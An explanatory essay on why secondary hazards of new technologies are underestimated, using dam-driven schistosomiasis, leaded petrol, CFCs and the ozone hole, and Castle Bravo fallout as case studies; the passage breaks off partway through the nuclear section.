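# Secondary and Unanticipated Hazards of New Technologies, and Why They Are Underestimated

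## What secondary hazards are, and what it means to underestimate one

A secondary hazard, which some writers call a second-order harm, is a harm that a technology causes through at least one intermediate change in the environment, people's behaviour, an institution or some other system. A direct hazard is a harm that a technology does to those it acts on immediately, whether it works as designed, breaks or is misused. For example, when a dam bursts and drowns people in the village below, that is a direct hazard. An intact dam can also create a secondary hazard by turning a salty, fluctuating river into calm fresh water where disease-carrying snails can breed.

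People often say that engineers, companies and governments underestimate secondary hazards. This may be true, but the claim needs some definitions before anyone can test it. Most of the examples people give are disasters, which are a poor sample, and people usually say a hazard was "underestimated" without citing any estimate.

### Hazard and risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, while a risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that an advanced AI system is safe, adopts this definition of risk. A canal full of infected snails is a hazard even if nobody wades in it, but the risk depends on who does. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* similarly describes disaster risk as the consequence of a hazard meeting whatever makes people exposed and vulnerable to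 it. A technology can therefore raise a risk without changing the hazard, just by moving people closer to it.

In 1992 the United Nations' humanitarian department began its definition of a hazard with the words "a threatening event", which fits an explosion better than a poison that builds up over thirty years. The UN General Assembly adopted a broader definition in 2017, published in *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* by the UN's disaster-risk office, UNDRR. It covers any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, illness, damage, social and economic disruption or environmental degradation, which is wide enough to include slow and indirect harm. People may still think of hazards more narrowly. UNDRR's own examples of technological hazards include toxic wastes, factory explosions and dam failures, so they count a dam as a hazard because it can fail,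 not because of harm it might do while working.

### A dam that did its job

Schistosomiasis, or bilharzia, is a disease caused by parasitic worms that live for years in human blood vessels. Their eggs leave the body in urine and faeces. Where sanitation is poor, the eggs wash into fresh water and hatch into larvae that infect a particular kind of snail. The larvae multiply inside the snail, and hundreds to thousands of them swim out each day and bore through the skin of anyone washing, fishing or wading nearby. Infection can cause chronic pain, anaemia and stunted growth, and in the worst cases liver failure or bladder cancer.

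In 1986 the Diama Dam began to keep seawater out of the lower Senegal River so that people could farm there. According to *Urogenital schistosomiasis in three different water access in the Senegal river basin*, nobody had reported intestinal schistosomiasis in the delta before then, and the urinary form infected an average of about 10% of people in villages on higher ground. Two years later researchers found the intestinal form in the town of Richard Toll, and a major outbreak followed. The outbreak depended on the dam working as its builders intended. *Land use impacts on parasitic infection* explains that the dam shut out the salt, steadied the water level and let plants grow, which allowed snails that cannot tolerate salt to establish themselves, and the irrigation works gave them still more habitat.

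Dams may also increase schistosomiasis by cutting off river prawns, which eat the snails and have to migrate to brackish water to breed, as Sokolow, Jones and colleagues (2017) argue in *Nearly 400 million people are at higher risk of schistosomiasis*. When researchers put prawns back at one village's water-access point, people there were reinfected at a lower rate than people in a nearby comparison village. Sokolow and colleagues then compared infection before and after the construction of 14 large African dams, and found that it rose more where the dams stood within the prawns' historical range than where they stood beyond it. This pattern is consistent with their argument, but the evidence is indirect because they had no counts of the prawns.

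The case is awkward for one common way of defining second-order harm. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, trace first-order risks to choices in a system's design and to the ways it can fail, and second-order risks to what those failures then do in the world. They like the scheme partly because a practitioner can drop a second-order risk whenever the system lacks the first-order risk behind it. An assessor who applied that rule to the Diama Dam, and found the concrete sound and the gates working, might have crossed disease off the list. (Tan and colleagues do count a system's intended use among its first-order risks, which leaves a way back in.)

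### Merton's five causes

In his 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of why deliberate action has results that the actor did not expect. He named five causes, and noted that unforeseen results need not be bad.

One cause is ignorance, meaning that people lack the knowledge they would need to predict the outcome. The prawns are a fair example, since the hypothesis about them was still recent in 2017, three decades after the Diama Dam closed the river. Merton did not think ignorance was always a fault, because finding things out takes time and effort, and at some point people have to act.

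Error is worse, because people reason badly from the information they have. A common error is to assume, out of habit, that what worked before will work again somewhere else. In 1935, scientists working for Australian sugar growers released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop, encouraged by reports of success in Puerto Rico. The toads did little to control the beetles and became pests themselves.

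Then there is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Someone wants the first result so much that they never consider the others. An ordinary example is a farmer who waters for this year's harvest without thinking about the salt that each watering leaves in the soil.

Basic values can have the same effect, because people who think an act is right in itself may not ask what follows from it. Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, is that the Protestant devotion to hard work and self-denial produced wealth, which then weakened the devotion to self-denial.

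Merton's last cause is the self-defeating prediction, in which a public forecast changes the situation it describes. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialist agitation helped them organise and bargain together, which Merton argued slowed the process Marx had described. The same mechanism makes hazards harder to count, because a warning that prevents harm can later look like a false alarm.

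Merton mostly considered single acts. His analysis therefore leaves out hazards that one organisation understands but another causes, which is a large gap for technology.

### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

Over the decades, social scientists largely replaced Merton's word "unanticipated" with "unintended". In *Unintended but not Unanticipated Consequences* (2015), Frank de Zwart argued that this change obscured consequences that nobody wanted but somebody expected. A government that builds an irrigation scheme knowing it will spread bilharzia accepts the disease without intending it. Calling the outbreak an "unintended consequence" is accurate, but it suggests that nobody foresaw it.

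"Unanticipated", then, should mean that the people who made the decision did not expect the harm when they made it. Others may have known about the hazard, so for every case we should ask whether it was unknown, known but discounted, or known but nobody's responsibility. A hazard was discounted if someone stated it in time and the decision-makers gave it little or no weight. It was nobody's responsibility if the people who knew about it were not the people with the power to act.

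Dams illustrate all three answers. In Upper Egypt, the Aswan Low Dam allowed irrigation to spread in the 1930s, and infection in some areas rose from below 20% of people to 75%. Sokolow and colleagues recount that engineers disputed any link to the dam. That looks like discounting, though the mechanism was unclear then and is still not fully clear. More outbreaks settled the dispute. In 1950 the Executive Board of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that governments should hear about "the danger to health entailed by the establishment of irrigation schemes" in places where the disease was present. Three years later, a WHO expert committee observed that health administrations and irrigation authorities were still not co-operating, so the hazard was officially documented but nobody was responsible for it.

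*Schistosomiasis and water resources development in Africa* (Sule, El Lahham and colleagues, 2025) still finds little co-ordination between the water, farming and energy sectors, and suggests that environmental and social impact assessments have not often treated the disease as a major issue. WHO had issued its general warning thirty-six years before the Diama Dam closed the river, but the part that prawns may play was not tested in the field until decades afterwards. Whether the hazard was "known" therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. The general warning was specific enough to inform the decision to build, because a planner could budget for a clinic without knowing about the prawns.

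### How the harm travels

Secondary harm mostly goes by one of five routes, and irrigation can illustrate them all.

- Accumulation: each watering leaves a trace of salt in the soil, harmless in one season and ruinous over many.
- Scale: one pump barely touches an aquifer that ten thousand pumps will empty.
- Changed behaviour: households near the new water turn to irrigated crops and wade more.
- Dependence: once farms rely on the fresh water, nobody can let the sea back in against the snails without losing the crops too.
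- Interaction with other systems: the dam stops the prawns, and the prawns had been eating the snails.

A trial of one pump on one field for one season would miss nearly all of this. (AI researchers have a name, structural risk, for harm that comes through altered incentives and institutions without any single party's error or malice.)

In *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), the historian of technology Edward Tenner distinguished side effects from "revenge effects," in which a technology defeats its own purpose. Hair loss from chemotherapy is a side effect, but a second, equally lethal cancer caused by the treatment is a revenge effect. By this definition, salt buildup from irrigation is a revenge effect because it lowers the harvests that the water was supposed to raise. Bilharzia is a side effect, at least until it makes farmers too ill to farm. The distinction affects who notices the harm.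 An irrigation authority can see falling yields in figures it already collects, but blood in children's urine is seen at a clinic, if there is one, that answers to a different ministry.

### What "underestimated" has to mean

A person or organization underestimated a hazard if their estimate of the harm at a given time was lower than the harm measured later. To check a claim that a hazard was underestimated, we need to know who made the estimate, when they made it, and what the later measurement was.

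It matters who underestimated a hazard, because some parties know much more about it than others. In 1950 WHO's board did not underestimate the danger of irrigation in areas with bilharzia, even if the irrigation authorities did, and saying that "society failed to foresee" the danger ignores this difference. Often the decision-makers made no estimate at all. This had the same effect on the decision as an estimate of zero, but it is much weaker evidence of what anyone believed. Perhaps nobody thought of the disease, or somebody thought of it and dismissed it, or everybody assumed it was another department's responsibility.

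The date of the evidence matters because people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. So a memo written at the time is better evidence than an engineer's later recollection.

Most claims about how dams affect infection lack adequate measurements. Sule and colleagues found usable reports on 54 dams and irrigation schemes in 32 African countries, but only 11 of those came with data on how much infection had changed. About 1,600 medium and large dams operate in the affected parts of the continent. Nobody properly measured infection before most of them were built, so nobody can now say how wrong any forecast was. Even a good before-and-after comparison can mislead because drug campaigns and migration also change infection rates, which is why Sokolow and colleagues included nearby rivers without dams.

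The choice of which harm to measure also matters. A meta-analysis by Steinmann and colleagues, reported by Sokolow and colleagues, found that people living near irrigated land were 4.7 times as likely to have intestinal schistosomiasis as people living far from it, but only 1.1 times as likely to have the urinary form. The evidence on the Aswan High Dam, built in the 1960s, is less clear. Sule and colleagues report that the urinary form declined significantly after the dam was built, because regulated flow left the snails less habitat, while the intestinal form may have increased until 1983. *An Epidemiological Trend of Urogenital Schistosomiasis in Ethiopia*, however, lists "Aswan dam" among those that reportedly made the urinary form worse. It does not specify which Aswan dam, and the sources may disagree because it means the older one. Whether a planner's 1960 forecast of "more bilharzia"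 would have been correct therefore depends on the form of the disease and the dam.

A single bad outcome hardly ever shows that someone set a probability too low. Suppose planners gave each of ten dams a one-in-ten chance of an outbreak. One outbreak among the ten would fit their forecast. Six would suggest that the forecast was probably too low, because if the dams were independent and the forecast were right, six or more outbreaks would occur fewer than twice in ten thousand tries. Judging the forecast therefore requires a set of cases that includes the dams where nothing happened.

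## Leaded petrol and CFCs, from 1921: products tested only for immediate harm

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped to develop leaded petrol in the early 1920s and, a few years later, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists and doctors tested both products for danger to the people who made or handled them. Those tests revealed little about the worst harm, which came from lead building up in children's bodies and CFCs damaging the ozone layer some twenty kilometres overhead. Doctors warned about lead in the streets before most drivers had bought leaded petrol, but nobody in 1930 could have worked out what CFCs would do to the ozone layer.

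For leaded petrol, unlike most African dams, there is a word-for-word record of who expected what. On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought engineers, doctors, officials and trade unionists together in Washington for a day, and the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) reports what they said.

### Getting the lead out of the engine

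An engine gets more work out of its fuel when it compresses it more, but with the petrol of the time, high compression made engines "knock" because the fuel burned far too fast. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, told the conference that his team had tried iodine, aniline and compounds of selenium and tellurium before lead. The successful engine test was on 9 December 1921, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*. Roughly one part of tetraethyl lead in 1,300 parts of petrol stopped the knock, making the compound forty or fifty times as effective as anything the team had used before.

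When leaded petrol burned, the lead formed an oxide that fouled the spark plugs, so the engineers added a bromine compound, which turned the lead into a form that left with the exhaust. The engine therefore had to release lead into the street air to run properly.

Kettering also mentioned that alcohols and some other fuels allowed high compression without knocking. In *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, the historian William Kovarik (1994) argues that General Motors had viable alternatives. In *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, Kovarik (2005) accuses executives of falsely claiming that there were none. Kettering's own statement supports Kovarik on the chemistry, but it is less clear whether anyone could have supplied enough alcohol at a price drivers would pay.

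### Deaths in the plants

Concentrated tetraethyl lead passes through the skin and damages the brain. In October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey became disoriented and then violent, and several died. Men had already died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told the conference that counts of the dead ranged from 11 to 15. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* later put the toll at no fewer than 17.

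The manufacturers treated the deaths as a problem of plant design and discipline. A du Pont manager said his company had misjudged the ventilation and corrected it. Midgley blamed the men's carelessness, and said that with enough discipline and machinery they need never touch the liquid. Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physiologist hired by General Motors to investigate the Dayton plant, reported that 18 of about 100 men had shown some symptom since the previous August, and hoped to reduce the number to almost none. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's public health school, thought that was a lot, but believed factories could make the liquid reasonably safely.

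The deaths had forced the makers to suspend sales on 5 May and had led to the meeting in Washington. They also made it easy to focus on the wrong danger, the poisoning of workers. That was a direct hazard, which a company could reduce with fans, masks and closed pipes. Edsall's doubts were about garages and exhaust, for which nobody had proposed similar protections.

### What the doctors expected

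Alice Hamilton of Harvard, who knew as much about industrial poisons as any American, told the conference that lead was a slow, cumulative poison that rarely produced striking symptoms. She had never known anyone to make a lead trade entirely safe, even with a conscientious employer and a doctor on the premises. She argued that employers could at least control conditions in a factory, but nobody could control them across a whole country. She asked the chemists to find an alternative, pointing out that during the war Britain had replaced a poisonous varnish for fighter planes after about a dozen deaths, even though it badly needed the planes.

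Henderson estimated that a man who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead. He based this on carbon monoxide measurements that he and a colleague had made in New York's streets, and on roughly how much lead an engine would emit for each litre of that gas. An authority he cited thought that one milligram a day would almost certainly poison someone in time. That left very little margin, although Henderson's figure was an upper estimate because it assumed that no lead would stick in the exhaust system.

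Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead across the country each year. His arithmetic was correct, since each gallon would receive three cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead, containing a little over three grams of lead, and Americans expected to burn 15 billion gallons the next year.

The other side replied with cases of exposure that had caused no obvious illness. A naval commander had just flown for ten hours with leaded exhaust blowing over his face, and his doctor found nothing wrong with him. Kehoe had treated a monkey with leaded petrol 83 times, and it was lively and playful apart from a sore back. Pennsylvania's chief of industrial hygiene was convinced that street cleaning would wash New York's lead into the sewers and leave it at the bottom of the Hudson. None of this answered Hamilton, because someone slowly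 accumulating a poison may feel well for years.

### The Kehoe rule

Kehoe then offered, on the industry's behalf, to end sales of leaded petrol as soon as anyone showed that it was an actual hazard. Until then, he argued, nobody should give up such a valuable material because of opinions. Frank Howard, who spoke for the companies, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that the decision should rest on facts rather than fears. Aub instead wanted somebody to prove first that so much lead dust was not poisonous.

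The historian Alan Loeb later called Kehoe's principle the Kehoe rule. The rule works when harm shows quickly, when somebody independent is looking for it, and when stopping the product stops the harm. If a new glue gives people a rash, for example, they notice within a day, and the rash clears up once shops withdraw the glue. Lead met none of these conditions. Jerome Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, adds that the rule suited the makers whether or not lead was harmful. If it was harmless, they would have been right all along, and if it was harmful, they could sell it until someone proved the harm, while the public carried the risk.

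Defenders of lead fairly replied, as one of them still did in 1975, that nobody can prove any substance absolutely safe. Taken literally, Aub's demand would have blocked nearly everything. But a government could have asked for less than absolute proof, such as a study with a specified length, group of people and test.

### A careful study of the wrong people

The conference voted for a study by a committee of seven experts, which was to be independent of industry money. The Surgeon General's committee (1926) reported the following January and did a good job in the time it had. Its doctors examined 252 men in Ohio without knowing who had worked with leaded petrol. The men were 77 drivers and 57 garage or petrol workers who used leaded petrol, smaller groups who did the same jobs with ordinary petrol, and 61 men from factories with a serious lead-dust problem.

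The doctors measured lead in the men's faeces. It exceeded a given level in 15% of the garage and petrol workers who handled leaded petrol, 6% of those who did not, and over 80% of the factory men. Drivers who used leaded petrol barely differed from drivers who did not. No driver or garage worker showed definite lead poisoning, so the committee saw "no good grounds" for a ban.

Finding no cases among 134 men was weak evidence that the fuel was safe for a whole country. If 2% of people with such exposure had fallen ill, a sample of that size would still have had roughly a one-in-fifteen chance of including none of them. The men had typically used the fuel for only about two years. They were also all adults, and all male, which mattered more than anyone on the committee could have known.

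The committee acknowledged most of this. It warned that wider use might create conditions very different from those it had studied, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause poisoning or less obvious degenerative disease. It said the investigation must not lapse and urged the government to ask Congress to fund it.

That part of the report had no effect. According to Nriagu, the Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left further research to the industry. Sales resumed in 1926. The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory and paid nearly all his salary, and he later boasted that it was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. Nriagu is a severe critic who sees strategy in almost every step the companies took, and motives are hard to document. But the dependence on industry research is not in doubt, because Kehoe described it himself.

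By the early 1970s American petrol was putting more than 270,000 tons of lead into the air each year, over five times Aub's estimate.

### Typical and natural

Kehoe based his case for safety on finding lead in every man he tested from Columbus, Ohio, where he believed nobody had sold leaded petrol. At the conference, Edsall suspected a laboratory error, and Aub reported that he had found no lead in the bones of most New Englanders he had analysed. Kehoe instead concluded that everybody carried some lead, that the body excreted about as much as it took in, and that a certain amount was therefore normal.

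Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead isotopes to date the Earth, knew how hard it was to find a sample that industry had not contaminated. In 1965 he disputed Kehoe's use of the word "normal". Working from the amounts of lead in rocks and seawater, he estimated that Americans carried as much as 100 times the lead of their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech, his university. He also put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, about a two-thousandth of the level in city air. The levels Kehoe had called normal were only typical, so every comparison of exposed people with "unexposed" Americans had compared people who had a lot of lead with people who had somewhat less.

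Patterson had shown that people were exposed to lead, but not that it injured them. He argued that poisoning must lie on a continuum, with real effects at levels too low to cause symptoms a doctor would notice, but he could not demonstrate those effects. Kehoe told a Senate hearing in 1966 that poisoning in infants did not begin below 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood.

### Milk teeth

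Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, needed a record of children's past exposure to lead. Lead in blood mostly reflects exposure over the last few weeks, but the dentine of a tooth stores lead for years, and six-year-olds shed teeth naturally. For *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children* (1979), Needleman, Gunnoe and colleagues collected milk teeth from schoolchildren near Boston and compared 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low ones. The high group had at least 27 parts per million, according to the public-health blog The Pump Handle, and the low group less than 5.1. None of the children had a diagnosis of lead poisoning.

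The high-lead children scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and speech processing. Their teachers also rated them worse on nine of eleven kinds of classroom behaviour. None of the 39 other variables the researchers examined, such as the parents' IQ, explained the differences.

This was still one observational study, and measuring lead in teeth does not show whether it came from petrol or paint. Critics attacked Needleman's statistics and later accused him of misconduct. Official inquiries cleared him of misconduct, though he had to correct some errors. The central finding held up because other researchers replicated it. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children over time, and found that IQ fell as blood lead rose, with the steepest fall at the lowest levels. Kehoe's threshold had been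 discredited long before then. *What can the study of lead teach us about other toxicants?* (Needleman, 1990) reported effects at 15 micrograms per decilitre of blood, less than a fifth of the level at which Kehoe had said poisoning began.

### The end of leaded petrol

The United States began to remove lead from petrol before Needleman published, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that car makers planned to use to clean up exhaust gases. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered stations to stock unleaded petrol for the new cars, and it separately ordered cuts in the lead content of leaded petrol on health grounds. The Ethyl Corporation sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court ended the Kehoe rule for American petrol by deciding that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving that anyone had been harmed.

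The cuts gave researchers something close to an experiment. Between 1976 and 1980 the use of lead in American petrol fell steeply, and a national survey found that average blood lead fell by 37%, closely tracking the decline. Old lead paint was still on walls, so its removal is unlikely to explain the drop. Other countries phased out leaded petrol over the next decades. Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, though many small aircraft still burn it.

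Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the total IQ loss from lead exposure. They took blood surveys from 1976 onwards, used petrol sales to estimate children's blood lead levels before then, and applied published estimates of the IQ lost at each level. They calculated a loss of 824 million IQ points among Americans alive in 2015, an average of 2.6 each, with the heaviest losses among people born in the 1960s and 1970s. The figure is much less precise than it looks, because nobody tested a national sample of children's blood in 1950. It also includes the effects of lead from paint and pipes. But the loss would still be large unless the estimate were too high by a very large factor.

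Decision-makers discounted the warnings about leaded petrol. Nobody in 1925 predicted that children who seemed well would lose a few IQ points, but Hamilton, Henderson and Aub had all warned that lead would build up in the general public without obvious symptoms. As with bilharzia, the general warning was specific enough to act on. Decision-makers heard it, and their own committee repeated it. Preventing the harm was also partly nobody's job, because the Surgeon General had no power to forbid the product. Henderson observed that the Surgeon General would not have had this difficulty if petrol had been a food.

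### A refrigerant with nothing wrong with it

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could poison a household. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues looked for a substitute that was neither toxic nor flammable, and chose dichlorodifluoromethane (CFC-12). Two years later he inhaled a lungful and gently blew out a candle with it to show the American Chemical Society, correctly, that it met both requirements. Makers of air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays also adopted CFCs, and by 1974 factories were producing around 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds, nearly all of which would eventually escape into the atmosphere.

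CFCs are safe to breathe because they react with almost nothing, and for the same reason almost nothing removes them from the air. Rain washes out gases that dissolve in water, but CFCs barely dissolve. Reactive fragments in the lower atmosphere break up many other pollutants, but not CFCs. The sunlight that reaches the ground is too weak to split them. They mix around the globe and, over several years, drift up into the stratosphere. There, ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

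No test available in 1930 would have revealed that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The physicist Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of that layer that same year. Nobody could detect CFCs at the concentrations found in open air until James Lovelock invented a sensitive enough instrument in the late 1950s, and chemists did not understand until about 1970 how traces of another gas might destroy a lot of ozone. Lovelock then took his detector to the Antarctic by ship and found CFC-11 throughout the voyage. In 1973 he and two colleagues wrote that these compounds presented "no conceivable hazard". He knew more than anybody about how much CFC was in the air, so it is hard to argue that Midgley should have foreseen the danger forty years earlier.

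### The chlorine cycle

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements and wondered what finally became of the gas. He and Mario Molina published an answer in *Nature* in 1974, in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes*. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground splits a chlorine atom from the molecule:

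CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl

The free chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and becomes chlorine monoxide:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

Chlorine monoxide then meets one of the single oxygen atoms that sunlight produces at that height:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is now free again. The last two steps have turned an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine can react with another ozone molecule. It may destroy tens of thousands before it leaves the stratosphere. Occasionally it reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, or chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Chemists call these two compounds reservoirs because they hold chlorine in a form that does not destroy ozone.

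Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and that their concentration would eventually reach 10 to 30 times the then-current level.

### Why nobody had measured any loss

The manufacturers objected that the theory was a computer exercise. They pointed out that nobody had found chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere or measured a loss of ozone, and that volcanoes and the sea gave off far more chlorine than refrigerators did. Du Pont, which had also manufactured tetraethyl lead, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Kehoe had made the same offer about leaded petrol.

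Some of these objections did not last. James Anderson of the University of Michigan detected chlorine monoxide with balloon-borne instruments in 1976. The natural chlorine mattered little, because sea salt and volcanic hydrogen chloride dissolve in water and rain removes nearly all of it before it gets near the stratosphere.

The objection that nobody had detected ozone loss from CFCs was different, because it was correct. How much this should have reassured anyone depends on how quickly the gas accumulates, which is easy to calculate.

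Suppose that factories emit a constant amount E each year, and that a molecule lasts τ years on average. If S is the stock in the air, then each year the stock gains E and loses S/τ:

dS/dt = E − S/τ

Starting from nothing, the stock after t years is

S(t) = Eτ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

and it finally levels off at Eτ, when losses equal emissions. CFC-12 lasts about 100 years. After ten years of constant emissions the stock is therefore 1 − e^(−0.1) of its final level, or 9.5%. It reaches 39% after fifty years and 63% after a hundred, and takes about 230 years to reach 90%.

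Suppose that those emissions would eventually destroy 7% of the world's ozone, and that the loss is proportional to the amount of gas in the air. After ten years the loss would be less than 0.7%, which would be hard to detect because ozone varies by more than that from year to year. The loss would take fifteen years to reach 1%. If everybody then stopped emitting at once, half of the accumulated gas would still be in the air sixty-nine years later. If regulators waited for measured harm before acting, most of the damage would become unavoidable before anyone could confirm it.

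Emissions were growing, which makes a present measurement even less informative. If emissions grow at a steady rate g and the gas has a lifetime τ, the stock settles at a fraction 1/(1 + gτ) of the level it would eventually reach if emissions stayed at the current year's rate. At 10% growth and a lifetime of 100 years, that fraction is one-eleventh. This calculation accounts for most of Molina and Rowland's "10 to 30 times".

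The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the eventual build-up of lead in bone the lead committee could have seen. Lead leaves bone with a half-life of perhaps twenty years, so after two years of steady exposure the skeleton holds about 7% of the lead it would eventually hold if the exposure continued. The committee therefore had good reason to worry about storage. Lead levels in blood respond within months, so this estimate does not cover all of lead's effects.

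### The hole that the models missed

Forecasts of ozone loss changed repeatedly over the next decade. The US National Research Council's 1976 report predicted that CFC emissions continuing at roughly 1970s rates would eventually reduce global ozone by about 7%. Its forecast rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. The changes came mostly from better laboratory measurements of how fast particular reactions occur. The United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but pressure for further action eased as the predicted losses fell.

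In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published *Large Losses of Total Ozone in Antarctica*. Their station at Halley Bay had measured overhead ozone since 1957. By 1984 its October average had fallen from around 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of overhead ozone, to below 200. The models had predicted losses of a few per cent over many decades, mostly at an altitude of about forty kilometres. Instead, a third of the ozone was already disappearing each spring, from much lower down. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged anything under 180 units as a probable error, and the NASA team was still checking the readings when the British paper came out.

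The models had left out clouds and included only reactions between gases. Those reactions could not do much damage in the lower stratosphere, because the chlorine cycle proposed in 1974 needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height, and because most of the chlorine there is held in reservoir compounds. Farman and his colleagues rightly suspected chlorine, but the gas reactions they proposed would not have been enough.

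In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the missing step. In the polar winter the stratosphere gets cold enough, below about −78°C, for thin clouds to form. On the surface of the cloud particles the two reservoirs react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas builds up in the dark, and the first spring sunlight splits it into free atoms. The nitric acid stays frozen in the particles, so there is little nitrogen dioxide around to lock the chlorine up again. The next year Luisa and Mario Molina described a cycle that could run without single oxygen atoms. Each of two chlorine atoms first destroys an ozone molecule, as before, and the two molecules of chlorine monoxide then pair up:

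ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2Cl + O₂

Two chlorine atoms can turn two ozone molecules into three molecules of ordinary oxygen, and both atoms are free again afterwards. In September 1987, instruments on a research aircraft flying through the ozone hole measured less ozone where there was more chlorine monoxide.

The forecasters had published ranges of uncertainty, but these mostly covered errors in the reactions in their models, and could not cover a kind of reaction that nobody had included. So the estimates had become more refined without getting closer to what was happening over Antarctica.

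### The Montreal Protocol

On 16 September 1987, while that aircraft was still making its flights, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments agreed to these cuts before scientists had settled the cause of the hole. In early March 1988 Du Pont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. Later that month a panel of scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments to the protocol required a full phase-out, by 1996 in richer countries and by 2010 elsewhere.

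When CFCs went on sale, nobody knew they could destroy ozone, and the hazard remained unknown for more than forty years. Scientists warned of it in 1974, and governments partly acted on the warning and partly discounted it. The treaty came thirteen years after that warning, while the first American limits on leaded petrol came forty-eight years after the lead conference. One likely reason is that CFC makers never controlled the research as Kehoe did, so university chemists, government laboratories and a polar survey could all investigate independently. It also helped that a few companies made most of the CFCs and could hope to sell the substitutes. The discovery was partly luck, since without those clouds the loss would have stayed small and hard to see for much longer. Even so, CFCs leave the air slowly, and a United Nations assessment in 2022 did not expect Antarctic ozone to return to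 its 1980 level until about 2066.

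## Nuclear weapons since 1945: fallout, fire and climate effects missing from the estimates

Governments have studied the direct hazard of nuclear weapons more closely than that of almost any other technology. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States exploded about two hundred bombs in the open air and measured their blast, heat and radiation. Unlike the lead industry, which had kept research on its product limited and in the hands of sympathetic researchers, nuclear planners had an enormous amount of research. But most of it concerned blast, and their estimates missed or left out much of the harm that windborne fallout, fire and smoke would cause.

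### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Tritium is scarce and decays within years, so the designers had the bomb make its own. They packed it with a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, and relied on neutrons from the explosion to split the lithium:

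⁶Li + n → ⁴He + T

Here n is a neutron, He is helium and T is tritium. This reaction uses lithium-6, the lighter kind of lithium. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would do almost nothing. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 as well:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + T + n

Splitting lithium-7 also makes tritium and leaves a free neutron. When the tritium fuses with deuterium, it releases another neutron, with about five times the energy needed to split more lithium-7. So the lithium-7, which the designers had discounted, also served as fuel.

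The designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive website. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and nearly double the top of the range. As with the ozone forecasts, the range did not allow for a reaction that the designers had left out.

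The Castle Bravo bomb exploded seven feet above an artificial island on the reef. A fireball that close to the ground sucks up pulverised coral, which picks up radioactive debris and falls back to earth downwind. Forecasters had expected high-altitude winds to blow the fallout away, according to The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It*. They also had little data for predicting how much fallout there would be. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), includes a chart for which analysts scaled up the fallout from a 1.2-kiloton surface test in Nevada. Even Bravo's predicted yield was 5,000 times larger than that test's.

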